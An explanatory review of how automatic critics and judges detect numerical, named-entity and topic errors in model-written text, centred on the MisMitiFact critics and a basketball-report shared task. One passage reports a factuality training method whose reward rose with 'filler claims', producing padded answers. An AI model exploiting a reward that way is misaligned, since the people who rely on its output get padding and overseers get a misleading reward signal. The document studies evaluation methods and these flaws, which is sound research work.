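# Detecting numerical, named-entity and topic errors in text written by language models

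## Numerical, entity and topic errors, and how critics are tested

Language models write fluent prose, but some of their factual claims are wrong. Researchers call these mistakes hallucinations. Nobody can check every generated text by hand, so many groups have built programs that look for the mistakes automatically. These programs are usually language models too. A critic is a model that reads another model's text and identifies the errors in it. A judge only scores or ranks texts, which can include a critic's output. Human raters are people who mark or score errors.

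Critics catch some kinds of error more often than others, but results differ on which kinds are hardest to catch. A numerical error is a wrong number, date or quantity. An entity error is a wrong person, place, organisation or other named thing. A topic error is a failure to address the claim or question at hand, even if every statement in the text is true. Xu, Zhang and Deng (2025), in *Generating Grounded Responses to Counter Misinformation via Learning Efficient Fine-Grained Critiques*, trained one small critic for each kind, and the topic critic scored lowest. Other tests have found the opposite order.

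### One claim and four replies

The critics that Xu and colleagues built check short replies to false claims. In one example, the claim is that 122,000 people are sleeping rough in Australia. The evidence, which is the source text a critic checks a reply against, shows that 122,494 people were homeless and that 7,636 of them were sleeping rough. Whoever made the claim used the number of all homeless people as the number sleeping rough, who were only 6% of the total. *Homelessness and homelessness services*, a page from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, has the same counts and shows where most of the other homeless people were living: 47,895 in severely crowded dwellings, 24,291 in supported accommodation and 22,137 in boarding houses.

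Here are four possible replies.

- Correct: "Only 7,636 people in Australia were sleeping rough."
- Numerical error: "Only 122,494 people in Australia were sleeping rough."
- Entity error: "Only 7,636 people in New Zealand were sleeping rough."
- Topic error: "In Australia, 122,494 people were experiencing homelessness."

The last reply does not contradict the evidence, and it repeats the first of the two figures accurately. But it omits rough sleeping, so a reader still cannot tell whether the claim is false and might well take 122,494 as confirmation.

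Xu and colleagues define two properties of a good reply that distinguish this case from the others. A reply is faithful if the evidence supports every statement in it. It refutes the misinformation if it is faithful and also makes clear that each false statement in the claim is false. The reply with the topic error above is faithful but does not refute the misinformation. A critic that checks only the reply's statements, one at a time, will pass it because it never checks whether the reply addresses the claim's false statements.

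The same mistake can fit more than one kind of error, so any count of errors by kind depends partly on a rule for choosing between them. The reply with the wrong number could be corrected by changing 122,494 to 7,636. Changing "sleeping rough" to "homeless" would also make the sentence true, but would turn it into the topic error. The New Zealand reply is also partly a topic error, since the claim was about Australia. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, found the same problem in computer-written basketball reports. One sentence credited Lou Williams with 30 points, six rebounds and seven assists, but the figures belonged to Solomon Hill. The sentence has one entity error if the name is corrected, or three numerical errors if the figures are corrected instead. They told their raters to choose the reading that needed the fewest corrections, and to favour names over numbers.

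### What a critic receives and returns

In the homelessness example, the critic receives the claim, the evidence and the reply. For the wrong number, it should return a single sentence: "122,494 is not correct, the correct number is 7,636". The entity critic has a matching template. The topic critic's template states what the claim is about and then what the reply is about instead. A critic that finds no error returns a line such as "The numbers are correct". The model that wrote the reply then receives all three critics' sentences and writes a new version.

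The sentence about 122,494 reports that an error exists, locates it by naming the faulty words, and corrects it. Many systems don't do all three. FEVER, a widely used collection of 185,445 claims, tests only whether a system can tell if evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient to decide. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) point out in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* that this doesn't identify which part of the claim is wrong. In their own tests, at the Japanese newspaper company Nikkei, models had to locate errors by either copying out the faulty sentence or marking the faulty words. Thomson and Reiter asked for the position and category of each mistake but did not require a correction. It is reasonable to ask for an error's location without a correction, because anyone can see that the heaviest person on record did not weigh 635 grams, even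 without knowing the true figure.

Topic errors fit this scheme badly. No single word in "122,494 people were experiencing homelessness" is wrong. The error is the whole reply, so the only way to correct it is to give a different answer.

Critics that write freely instead of filling in a template can also stray off topic. Xu and colleagues quote feedback on the same example from SELF-REFINE, a method in which a model comments on its own draft. The feedback is 124 tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word), compared with 28 for the three template critics together. In part of it, the model criticizes the reply for not mentioning that most homeless people are male. That is irrelevant to how many people sleep rough, and a model that followed the advice would move its reply off topic.

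### Recall and precision

Suppose a batch of replies contains six numerical errors and four topic errors. A critic reports eight errors. Five of its reports match numerical errors, one matches a topic error, and two are false alarms. Recall is the share of real errors that the critic found, which is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Precision is the share of its reports that match real errors, which is 6 out of 8, or 75%.

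Precision and recall are each easy to raise alone. A critic that flags every sentence has perfect recall but poor precision, while one that reports only a single glaring error has 100% precision but, in this batch, 10% recall. Researchers therefore often report a combined figure, F1, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. For the imaginary critic, F1 is 67%. Overall figures also hide differences between kinds of error. The imaginary critic's 60% recall comes from finding five of six numerical errors (83%) but only one of four topic errors (25%).

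Iwamoto and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, newspaper articles containing errors and asked it to mark the wrong words without any evidence to consult. Of the words it marked, 78.7% were errors (precision), but it found only 38.8% of the errors (recall), for an F1 of 52.0%.

### Planted and natural errors

Measuring recall requires a complete list of the real errors, and making that list by hand is slow. Thomson and Reiter had three raters check each basketball report. Each rater took 20 to 30 minutes on a text of about 300 words, and the total cost was around US$30 a text. The cheap alternative is to plant errors, which means inserting them on purpose to train or test a critic. Natural errors are those that a writer or a model makes without being told to.

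The wrong number in the homelessness example was planted. Xu and colleagues took explanations that journalists had written for fact-checking sites and replaced a number with a different one from the same evidence, in this case 7,636 with 122,494. They did the same with names. For topic errors, they prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the explanation so that it did not address the claim but stayed on the subject of the evidence. Because they knew what they had changed, they knew what the critic should return.

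Planting errors on a large scale is easy. Murugesan, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023), in *MISMATCH*, used templates to produce about 200,000 pairs of sentences, each pair with a known kind of mismatch or none. Their model named the kind correctly for 98% of the pairs held out from training. Such figures probably overstate how well a critic detects the errors that language models make on their own, because a critic can learn regularities in the templates that those errors don't share.

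Iwamoto and colleagues tested the same model on both kinds of error. Its F1 was 52.0% on planted errors, as noted above, but 16.9% on 147 errors for which Nikkei had printed corrections. Those human mistakes had already got past journalists and editors, so they may be harder to spot than the errors language models ordinarily make. Still, evidence from model-written text points the same way. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which are judges that output a single number for the quality of a reply. The judges were worse at ranking a correct reply above faulty ones when models had made the errors without being told to than when models had been instructed to insert subtle errors.

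Neither kind of test has perfectly reliable labels. Replacing one name for Europe with another can leave the sentence true, and 30 of the Nikkei test cases contained no factual error. With natural errors, someone first has to decide what is wrong. Malik and colleagues used two language models to do this and discarded the cases where the models disagreed, around 30% of the total.

### Ratings and best-of-four choices

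Critics are also scored with ratings, as well as with recall and precision. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, prompted with a method called G-Eval, rate from 1 to 5 how accurately each critic identified the inconsistencies between a reply and the evidence. Such a rating has no fixed unit, and a 4 does not mean that the critic found 80% of the errors. Converting the rating to a percentage does not give recall either, and it requires an arbitrary choice, because a 4 becomes 80% if it is divided by 5 but 75% if the scale is taken to run from 0% at 1 to 100% at 5.

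*RewardBench 2* mostly has judges choose between replies instead of rating them. The judge gets a prompt and four replies, one good and three faulty, and its score is the share of prompts for which it ranks the good reply first. Guessing yields 25%, compared with 50% in tests with two replies. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses the same benchmark and describes shuffling the four replies beforehand, so that a judge cannot score well by always picking the same position. This task is much less demanding than a critic's, because the judge only has to rank the good reply above the others and need not identify an error or even notice that the other three contain one.

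How a language model is asked to judge replies affects how well it does. Malik and colleagues also had models rate each reply separately from 1 to 10, and the models often gave several replies the same rating. They counted a two-way tie for first place as half a point, a three-way tie as a third and a four-way tie as a quarter. For each model, they published the result from whichever method gave the better one. Raw scores from different reward models can't be compared directly because each model has its own output range, so the team converted scores to ranks before comparing the models' preferences.

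A recall of 60%, a rating of 4 and a best-of-four score of 60% are different kinds of quantity, and no formula converts one into another. A critic that reports nothing has a recall of zero, a judge that guesses gets 25% on the best-of-four test, and the lowest possible rating is 1. Only the ranking of error types within each test can be compared across tests, and even that depends on how hard the test's makers made their examples of each type.

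### How existing lists name these errors

A test can measure topic errors only if its list of errors includes them, and most lists do not. The exception is Scarecrow, a list of ten problems that Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) drew up for human raters in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* The raters read a one-sentence prompt and a paragraph continuing it, then marked the problems in the paragraph.

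| List | Numerical error | Entity error | Topic error | Some other categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball, Thomson and Reiter | Number | Name | None | Word, Context, Not checkable |
| MISMATCH, Murugesan and colleagues | Numerical Error | Entity Error | None | Question Error, Out of Reference, Negation |
| Scarecrow, Dou and colleagues | Bad Math | Encyclopedic | Off-Prompt | Commonsense, Self-Contradiction, Needs Google |

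The columns correspond only roughly. Entity Error in MISMATCH includes writing that a dog chased a rat when it chased a cat, though neither animal is a named entity. Bad Math covers errors in arithmetic and conversion, such as equating £1,000 with $18,868. But a rater would probably put the figure of 122,494 rough sleepers under Needs Google, the label for statements that have to be looked up. Off-Prompt is broader than a topic error because it includes text that contradicts the prompt as well as text unrelated to it. In one example, a headline about record economic growth in China is followed by text in which the economy shrinks by 10%, which is wrong but on topic.

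Some neighbouring categories resemble topic errors but are distinct from them. A Context error in the basketball list is a statement that is literally true but misleading where it stands. For example, "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points", straight after a sentence about the Grizzlies' scoring, implies that Thomas played for the Grizzlies. He played for the other side, but the sentence is still about the game. In MISMATCH, Question Error means that a generated question asks something different from the reference question, and Out of Reference means that the text adds detail missing from the reference. An off-topic reply might receive the Out of Reference label, but so would a relevant addition.

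The Nikkei list has eleven categories, four of them for numbers and none for topic. Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Factual Inconsistencies in Summaries*, use five types of error, with no separate category for topic or numbers. Topic is probably missing because these lists grew out of work on summaries, data reports and printed corrections, where a text has to agree with its source or with the facts but doesn't have to answer a claim. Tests built on such lists can rank number errors against name errors, but they don't measure topic errors.

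### Off topic from the start, or by degrees

Off-Prompt also groups text that is off topic from the start with text that drifts off topic gradually. In one example from Dou and colleagues, the prompt is about people presenting their best selves on social media, but the continuation opens by advertising a custom-size poster and never returns to the topic. In an example of drift, GPT-3 was given a first sentence about the rumoured Apple car. It continued with Apple's talks with manufacturers about an electric vehicle, moved on to CarPlay, Apple's software for car dashboards, and ended with the company's 2015 developer conference and a remark about Mondays.

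A reply to the homelessness claim could drift in the same way: "Only 7,636 people in Australia were sleeping rough. Homelessness as a whole grew from 95,300 people in 2001 to 122,000 in 2021, after a dip to 89,700 in 2006." AIHW has all of these figures, and the first sentence answers the claim. A critic that marks passages can show where the reply goes off topic. If the critic returns a single verdict, it has to weigh the good opening against the irrelevant rest, and sensible people could disagree about the result. Long answers leave more room for padding. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports "filler claims" in about two fifths of the long answers from every training method that produced long answers. One of those methods used a reward that rose with the number of filler claims, because its term for factuality outweighed its term for relevance.

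## The 2025 study that found topic errors hardest to detect

Xu and colleagues built their three critics as part of MisMitiFact, a system that drafts replies to false claims and then corrects the drafts. They wanted it to be efficient enough to keep up with social media. SELF-REFINE calls a large model a second time to get its comments, whereas MisMitiFact gets them from much smaller models. The ranking of error types was a by-product of rating each small critic separately.

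### From first reply to rewrite

In MisMitiFact, an ordinary language model receives a false claim and the evidence and writes a first reply. The team tried two open models from 2023 for this step, Vicuna-1.5 and LLaMA-2, without altering either. The three critics then read the reply. Each is a copy of T5-large that the team trained further on a single kind of error. T5-large has 0.738 billion parameters, compared with 6.74 billion for the LLaMA-2 model. The first model then uses the critics' three sentences to rewrite its reply.

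In the homelessness example, the first reply gave the right count of rough sleepers but stated that 66% of all homeless people were men. That percentage applies to rough sleepers, and the figure for all homeless people is 57%. The number critic returned "66 is not correct, the correct number is 57", the other two critics found nothing wrong, and the rewrite had the right percentage. Neither version mentions the speaker's claim that one in seven were children of 12 or younger, although the evidence puts children under 12 at 3% of rough sleepers. The rewrite therefore does not fully refute the speaker's claim by the team's own definition. The topic critic missed this omission in the first reply, probably because its training examples were replies about the wrong subject rather than incomplete replies about the right one.

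On one machine, MisMitiFact's small critics produced 0.925 critiques a second, 5.6 times as many as SELF-REFINE running on LLaMA-2. The two methods' final replies were about equally good, averaging 0.804 to 0.840 (out of 1) across five automatic measures for MisMitiFact and 0.784 to 0.828 for SELF-REFINE.

### How the team made the training examples

The team built the training set without writing critiques by hand. They taught a critic when to approve by pairing a journalist's unaltered explanation with a line of approval, and when to object by planting errors. They used a program called spaCy to find the numbers and names to swap, and made up to 20 altered versions for each claim.

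Gemini wrote the off-topic versions, three for each claim, and also worded the critique that went with each one.

The topic critic had a different task from the others, partly for reasons that have little to do with topic errors themselves. A critic can report a wrong number by copying two numbers into a template, but to report a topic error it has to write a summary of two subjects, and it can detect the error correctly but describe it badly.

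Writing style may also have misled the critic. A swapped number appears in a sentence written by a journalist, so the number is the only clue to the error. Gemini wrote each off-topic example in full, while a person wrote the on-topic counterpart. A critic could do well in training by telling the two styles apart, without learning much about relevance. Every reply it later judged came from a language model, so a critic that relied on style would wrongly flag many relevant ones. Xu and colleagues do not report a test for this, or any human check that Gemini's rewrites were off topic.

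### Health claims and tweets

The team worked with two collections of false claims. PUBHEALTH has about 11,800 claims on public health, each with evidence and an explanation by journalists, and the team used the 2,153 labeled "false" or "mixture". The other collection has 307 false claims about COVID-19 vaccines from Twitter, with replies by crowd workers. These tweets came without evidence, so the team used one page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, "Facts about COVID-19 Vaccines", as evidence for all of them.

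Both collections contain roughly one number for every two claims. The human-written replies differ far more, averaging 0.62 numbers and 1.19 names in PUBHEALTH, but 0.07 numbers and 0.60 names in replies to the tweets. The evidence also differs, with about 23 numbers per claim in PUBHEALTH and ten on the vaccine page.

### The ratings

GPT-4o-mini rated the critics from 1 to 5 on replies that Vicuna and LLaMA-2 wrote. Any errors in these replies occurred naturally, whereas the critics were trained on planted errors.

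| Claims | Model that wrote the replies | Number critic | Entity critic | Topic critic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUBHEALTH | Vicuna | 4.77 | 4.44 | 3.86 | 4.21 |
| PUBHEALTH | LLaMA-2 | 4.71 | 4.48 | 4.12 | 4.41 |
| COVID-19 tweets | Vicuna | 4.98 | 4.33 | 2.93 | 3.36 |
| COVID-19 tweets | LLaMA-2 | 4.96 | 4.38 | 4.08 | 4.18 |

In every row, the number critic has the highest rating, the entity critic the second highest and the topic critic the lowest. The topic ratings also vary the most, from 2.93 to 4.12. Xu and colleagues suggest that the "informal social media language and diverse topics" of the tweets could be the reason, although the topic critic was rated 4.08 on the same tweets when LLaMA-2 wrote the replies.

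In every row, the overall rating is lower than the mean of the other three ratings. For Vicuna's replies to the tweets, it is 3.36, while the mean is 4.08. Perhaps GPT-4o-mini gave the three critiques a separate joint rating, but the team does not explain the figure.

### Replies without the topic critic

In a separate experiment, called an ablation, the team removed either the topic critic or both the number and entity critics, then scored the final replies again. The results below show the effect on faithfulness, measured here by GPT-4o-mini's rating of whether the evidence supports the reply, converted to a scale with a maximum of 1.

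| Claims | Model that wrote the replies | All three critics | No topic critic | No number or entity critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUBHEALTH | Vicuna | 0.881 | 0.825 | 0.878 |
| PUBHEALTH | LLaMA-2 | 0.873 | 0.835 | 0.890 |
| COVID-19 tweets | Vicuna | 0.840 | 0.775 | 0.815 |
| COVID-19 tweets | LLaMA-2 | 0.815 | 0.773 | 0.796 |

Removing the topic critic lowered faithfulness in all four settings. Removing the other two critics together was less harmful in every setting, and in one it raised faithfulness. The topic critic made its largest difference, 0.065, in the setting where its rating was 2.93.

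Removing the topic critic lowered the accuracy of names in all four settings, by 0.014 to 0.039, while removing the number and entity critics changed it by no more than 0.006. Without the topic critic, refutation fell in three settings, by at most 0.044, and rose slightly in the fourth. This pattern is strange because an off-topic reply can be entirely faithful, so one would expect the loss of the topic critic to show up mainly in refutation. One possible explanation is that the model changes only the number when a number is corrected, but goes back to the evidence and writes a new reply when the objection is about topic. If so, an objection about topic might help even when it is mistaken.

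There is a good argument for giving the ablation more weight than the ratings. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose judging a critique by the correction it leads to. They had people examine critiques from an earlier benchmark, CriticBench, which counts a critique as good if its verdict on a solution is right. In 26% of cases the verdict was right but the critique was poor, and in another 14.6% the verdict was wrong but the critique was good. Judged by the corrections it led to, MisMitiFact's lowest-rated critic was the most useful of the three.

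But Tang and colleagues used mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where a correction is plainly right or wrong. The faithfulness scores come from GPT-4o-mini again. The ablation also has no row for replies that went through no critic. That comparison matters because most of the models Tang and colleagues tested did not improve their own answers by criticizing them, and some made them worse. The ablation is evidence that the topic critic adds something to the other two, but it doesn't show whether any of the critics improved on the first reply.

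### How G-Eval produces a rating

Xu and colleagues used an adapted form of G-Eval to get ratings from GPT-4o-mini, and they report no human check of those ratings. Liu, Iter and colleagues developed the method in *G-EVAL* (2023) to rate summaries and chatbot replies. The judge model receives a description of the task and a criterion, such as coherence on a scale from 1 to 5. It writes a list of steps for applying the criterion, which becomes part of the prompt, and then scores the text.

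Models usually return whole numbers, and often the same one again and again, which produces many ties. Liu and colleagues therefore weighted each possible score by the probability that the model would return it:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + 3 × p(3) + 4 × p(4) + 5 × p(5)

If a judge has a 60% probability of returning 5, a 30% probability of 4 and a 10% probability of 3, its probability-weighted score is 4.5. GPT-4's probabilities were not available, so they were estimated by asking it for each score 20 times. Xu and colleagues do not say whether they kept the weighting.

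When GPT-4 judged summaries, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.514 with those of human raters (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). This was better than any earlier method Liu and colleagues compared, but well short of full agreement. On a test of whether summaries agreed with their sources, the correlation was 0.611 with GPT-4 and only 0.461 with the weaker GPT-3.5, so the method may also work less well with a small model such as GPT-4o-mini. Liu and colleagues did not test the method on critiques, which are harder to rate because the judge has to find the errors in the reply before it can tell whether the critic found them.

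Xu and colleagues' criterion fits topic errors badly because it concerns inconsistencies between the reply and the evidence, and a true but irrelevant reply has none. A judge that applied it literally would give a low rating to a topic critic that correctly objected to such a reply. The prompt for the topic critic may have been worded differently, but the paper's description covers all three critics.

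GPT-4o-mini also frequently accepted vague or irrelevant explanations when Cheung, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *MSQA*, tested it as a judge of long answers to materials science questions. One question was about how a particular hydrogen bond affects a particular molecule, and GPT-4o-mini marked as correct an answer that discussed hydrogen bonding in general. It also passed an answer that called a solid electrolyte an anode material, an error that the larger GPT-4o caught.

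Leniency of this kind would especially distort the topic ratings. If a reply strays from the claim and the topic critic flags it, but GPT-4o-mini classes the reply as relevant, the flag will be counted as a mistake. The ratings would then penalize good topic critics and favor ones that approve everything.

The model has done reasonably well in other studies. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), it agreed with human raters on 93% of 200 replies labelled safe or unsafe, though 13 of its 14 mistakes were again lenient. In *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), it rated written reasoning from 1 to 5, which is closer to what Xu and colleagues asked of it. In 78% of cases its rating was within one point of a human rater's, and the rank correlation was 0.73. That is good enough to separate strong work from weak, but three of the four gaps between the entity and topic critics are well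 under one point. Averaging over many replies removes random disagreement but not a consistent tendency to accept irrelevant text.

### A critic that always approves

The number critic's near-perfect ratings on the tweets may reflect how rarely numbers occur. Replies by crowd workers average 0.07 numbers each, so at least 93% contain none. A critic that always returned "The numbers are correct" would be right at least that often.

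Suppose GPT-4o-mini rated a critic 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong. A critic that never reported a wrong number would then average 4.72 if seven in a hundred replies contained one, and 4.96 if only one in a hundred did. MisMitiFact's number critic got 4.98 and 4.96. The comparison is an inference, because the critics read replies by Vicuna and LLaMA-2, which had a page with ten numbers to draw on and may have quoted more of them than the crowd workers did. Still, ratings this high are weak evidence that the critic could find a wrong number. PUBHEALTH is a better test because its explanations contain more numbers, but at least 38% of them still contain none. The ratings there were 4.77 and 4.71.

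The same arithmetic makes the 2.93 look odd. If GPT-4o-mini gave only 5s and 1s, the topic critic was right on about 48% of Vicuna's replies to the tweets. A critic that flagged nothing would have done better unless more than half of those replies were off topic. Xu and colleagues do not report how many were, but if a fifth were, the critic wrongly flagged at least 32 of every 100 replies. GPT-4o-mini presumably used the middle of the scale too, so these figures are only illustrative. But they raise the possibility that the topic critic's main weakness was false alarms (low precision) rather than missed errors (low recall), as would happen if it had learned to recognize Gemini's style.

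Other researchers avoid the problem by scoring correct and faulty texts separately. *BenHalluEval* (2026), a test in Bengali, does this because a model that always gives the same verdict can look good if it is scored on only one of the two groups. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty texts that a judge flags and the share of correct texts that it passes, so a judge that approves every text scores 50%.

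Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give an example in which 83 of 1,000 texts broke a rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the other texts, while a second caught 57% and passed 92%. The second judge has the higher ordinary accuracy, 90% against 85%, but a judge that passed every text would score higher than both, at 91.7%. The first judge has the higher balanced accuracy, 81% against 75%. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) also reported balanced accuracy because it had unequal numbers of correct and faulty texts. Balanced accuracy can't be calculated for MisMitiFact's critics because Xu and colleagues do not give separate ratings for replies with and without errors.

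### Unequal training data

The critics also had different amounts of training data. Xu and colleagues used 80% of the claims for training, or about 1,720 from PUBHEALTH. With three rewrites per claim, that gives around 5,200 off-topic examples. At most 62% of the explanations contain a number, so with 20 versions of each there could be up to 21,000 examples with a wrong number. The true figure is probably lower, since some explanations contain several numbers and others none. Even so, the number critic may have trained on several times as many errors as the topic critic, which could explain some of its lead.

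The tweet data has the opposite imbalance, with more off-topic examples than wrong-number ones. About 246 tweets were available for training, which gives about 740 off-topic rewrites. The replies to those tweets contain only about 17 numbers in total. The vaccine page has ten numbers that could replace each one, so there are at most about 170 wrong-number examples.

How much this matters depends on whether Xu and colleagues trained separate critics for each collection, which they don't say. They mention taking 30 hours to train "the three critique models", which suggests a single set. In that case, PUBHEALTH supplied nearly all the wrong numbers, and the number critic had the advantage on every collection. If there were separate sets, the number critic for the tweets had by far the fewest examples and still got the highest rating in the table, 4.98. A shortage of training data then couldn't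 explain why the topic critic did worse on the tweets, and the number critic's high rating would more likely be due to the scarcity of numbers in the replies.

### Which gaps are larger than chance

Xu and colleagues publish no error bars, and model judges are noisy. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each text from the same judge, and at least one rating in five differed from that judge's most frequent score. *Rating Roulette* (2025) also found poor consistency between runs. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1's agreement with itself across three runs was 0.507 on a scale where researchers usually want 0.8.

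We can put an upper limit on the noise from the averages alone. For a given average, ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 are most spread out when all are 1s and 5s, which gives a variance of (5 − average) × (average − 1). The next table uses that worst case to calculate how large a gap chance could produce 95% of the time. It assumes that GPT-4o-mini rated each critic on 100 replies and that the ratings of different critics are independent.

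| Claims | Model that wrote the replies | Entity minus topic | Margin for chance | Number minus entity | Margin for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUBHEALTH | Vicuna | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| PUBHEALTH | LLaMA-2 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| COVID-19 tweets | Vicuna | 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| COVID-19 tweets | LLaMA-2 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.29 |

The figure of 100 is uncertain. Xu and colleagues say they evaluated 100 claims from each collection and kept 10% of the claims for testing, but 10% of the 307 tweets is only 31. If they did evaluate 100 tweets, at least 38 must have come from the training set, even if they used all the tweets set aside for testing and development. Critics trained on the claims would probably get higher ratings, which makes the 2.93 more striking. If they evaluated only the 31, the margin for the gap of 1.40 grows to 0.88, but the gap is still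 too large to be due to chance.

The topic critic's last place on Vicuna's replies is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. For LLaMA-2's replies, the gaps point the same way but are small enough to be chance. The number critic's lead over the entity critic is much less certain. On PUBHEALTH it is no larger than the margin of error, and on the tweets, where it exceeds that margin, the replies may have contained hardly any numbers to get wrong. None of these margins accounts for a consistent bias in GPT-4o-mini. With Vicuna's replies, a bias against correct objections about topic could have produced some or all of the gap.

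## The case that numbers and names are easier to check

The ranking that Xu and colleagues found has a plausible explanation that does not depend on their ratings. A number or a name takes up only a few words, so a critic can find the matching passage in the evidence and see whether the two agree. Someone who knew nothing about the subject could check figures against a table, and so could a fairly simple program. Relevance cannot be checked against a single passage in this way. To object to "122,494 people were experiencing homelessness" as a reply about rough sleepers, a critic has to work out what the claim calls for and notice that the reply leaves it out.

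### Extract, match and compare

Programs of this kind are older than today's chatbots. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) built one to score basketball reports that neural networks had written from tables of statistics. Each game has 628 records on average, and each record consists of an entity, a value and a type, such as (Russell Westbrook, 50, points).

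The program first lists every pair of an entity and a value in a sentence. "The Atlanta Hawks defeated the Miami Heat, 103-95" contains two teams and two scores, which makes four pairs. A classifier then predicts each pair's type or that the two are unrelated. It should label Miami Heat and 95 as points, and Miami Heat and 103 as unrelated. Finally, the program looks for the record "Miami Heat, 95, points" in the table. The metric, which the team called Relation Generation, consists of the number of extracted records that appear in the table and their share of all extracted records.

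Nobody had to label examples by hand to train the classifier, because the table supplies the type of each pair. Sometimes it supplies more than one. Rodney McGruder had five assists and five rebounds in that game, so "McGruder" and "five" fit two types. The training loss allows for this:

loss = −Σ log Σ p(type | entity, value)

The outer sum runs over the pairs in the text, and the inner sum runs over the types the table permits for each pair. If the table permits both assists and rebounds for a pair, the classifier does equally well by putting its probability on either. On reports it had not seen in training, the classifier was over 90% accurate, but it found only about 60% of the relations the records supported.

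Many later papers cited scores above 90% on the metric as evidence that their systems wrote accurate reports. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, then compared it with human raters, who had found 418 errors in 21 reports. Although the procedure is easy to describe, even an extended version of this metric, the first to be widely used, found only 34.3% of the wrong numbers and 38.8% of the wrong names. Its precision was 57.1% for numbers and 75.5% for names, and it could not report any other kind of error.

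### Where the procedure fails

Figures must be extracted before they can be checked, and extraction can fail. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) sorts wrong figures in financial text into three levels by how hard they are to detect. Simple pattern matching can find only the first level, amounts written with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion". By the study's estimate, a test limited to that level could understate the true error rate by a factor of ten. The search for less obvious errors counted some faithful paraphrases as mistakes.

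The matching step fails on calculated figures. "One homeless person in 16 was sleeping rough" is correct, but the number 16 appears nowhere in the evidence. A critic has to divide 122,494 by 7,636 to check it. Thomson and Reiter found the same difficulty in basketball reports. The data gave points only by quarter, so the metric could not check a half-time score of 64-52. It also could not check the claim that a player had "combined for 37 points in the last two games" (he had scored 33), because it had no data on the earlier game. The metric had difficulty with "double-double" too, which means ten or more in exactly two of five statistics. Checking this takes only counting, but the table has no record that lists double-doubles.

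A correct number can also be attached to the wrong person or thing. "In Australia, 7,636 homeless people were living in boarding houses" combines a real figure with a real category, but the figure for boarding houses is 22,137. A critic that only checked whether 7,636 occurred in the evidence would pass the sentence. Wiseman and colleagues' metric avoids this mistake by checking the entity and value together, but it can't tell which of them is wrong. Where the raters saw one wrong name, the metric usually reported several wrong numbers, and Thomson and Reiter had to adjust for this by hand. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) presents a detector for invented names, dates and citations, and gives as the detector's main limitation that many factual errors link real things in the wrong way.

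### The 2021 shared task

Thomson and Reiter next invited other teams to do better in a shared task, a competition in which every team works on the same data. The data were 90 basketball reports by three neural systems, in which human raters had marked the errors. The teams received 60 reports for training, and the organisers kept the other 30 for the test.

The best automatic entry, from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University (Charles-UPF), replaced the rigid table lookup with a comparison against text. A rule-based program turned the game's data into simple, true sentences, and the system selected the ones closest in meaning to each sentence of the report. A language model then took the report sentence and the selected sentences as input and marked the errors. The team trained this model on planted errors as well as on the 60 reports.

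Eurecom's entry extracted claims and turned them into database queries, mainly to check numbers. The National Institute of Japanese Literature (NIJL) combined rules for names and words with a classifier for numbers, and was the only team to consult human-written reports about the same games. Laval University entered an automatic system that highlighted likely errors, and a second entry in which a human rater used those highlights while marking the report. The table gives the recall Thomson and Reiter reported for each entry.

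| Type of error | Charles-UPF | NIJL | Laval, automatic | Eurecom | Laval, with a human rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.777 | 0.696 | 0.442 | 0.205 | 0.862 |
| Name | 0.750 | 0.358 | 0.594 | 0.000 | 0.920 |
| Word | 0.514 | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.014 | 0.679 |
| Context | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.750 |
| Not checkable | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.237 |
| All errors | 0.691 | 0.523 | 0.503 | 0.080 | 0.841 |

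Every entry found a larger share of the wrong numbers than of the wrong words. Charles-UPF was also more precise on numbers (0.750) and names (0.846) than on words (0.483). It is much less clear whether numbers or names are easier to check. Charles-UPF did slightly better on numbers and NIJL did far better on them, while both Laval entries did better on names.

The mistakes that all four automatic systems missed support the case for numbers more strongly. There were 84 of these among the 622 mistakes in the test. Cardinal numbers made up 33% of all the mistakes but only 8% of the missed ones, which is about seven missed out of roughly 205. At least one system therefore caught about 97% of the wrong cardinal numbers, compared with just over 80% of the other mistakes. Pooling the systems overstates how well they did, because it ignores their false alarms. Most of the number errors that NIJL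 and Laval's automatic system reported were not real.

Thomson and Reiter sorted the 84 by sentence type. Only 27 were in simple sentences, including one that credited Buddy Hield with Eric Gordon's statistics. Another 26 were in comparisons, such as a team "out-scoring" its opponents 28-28, and 14 were in sentences like "the only other Net to reach double figures in points was Ben McLemore". To check that sentence, a system has to establish that McLemore played for the Nets and reached double figures, find every teammate who also did, and confirm that the report had already mentioned them all. Eleven more depended on data from other games, and six described groups of players. Names and numbers are therefore among the hard cases when checking them takes more than a lookup.

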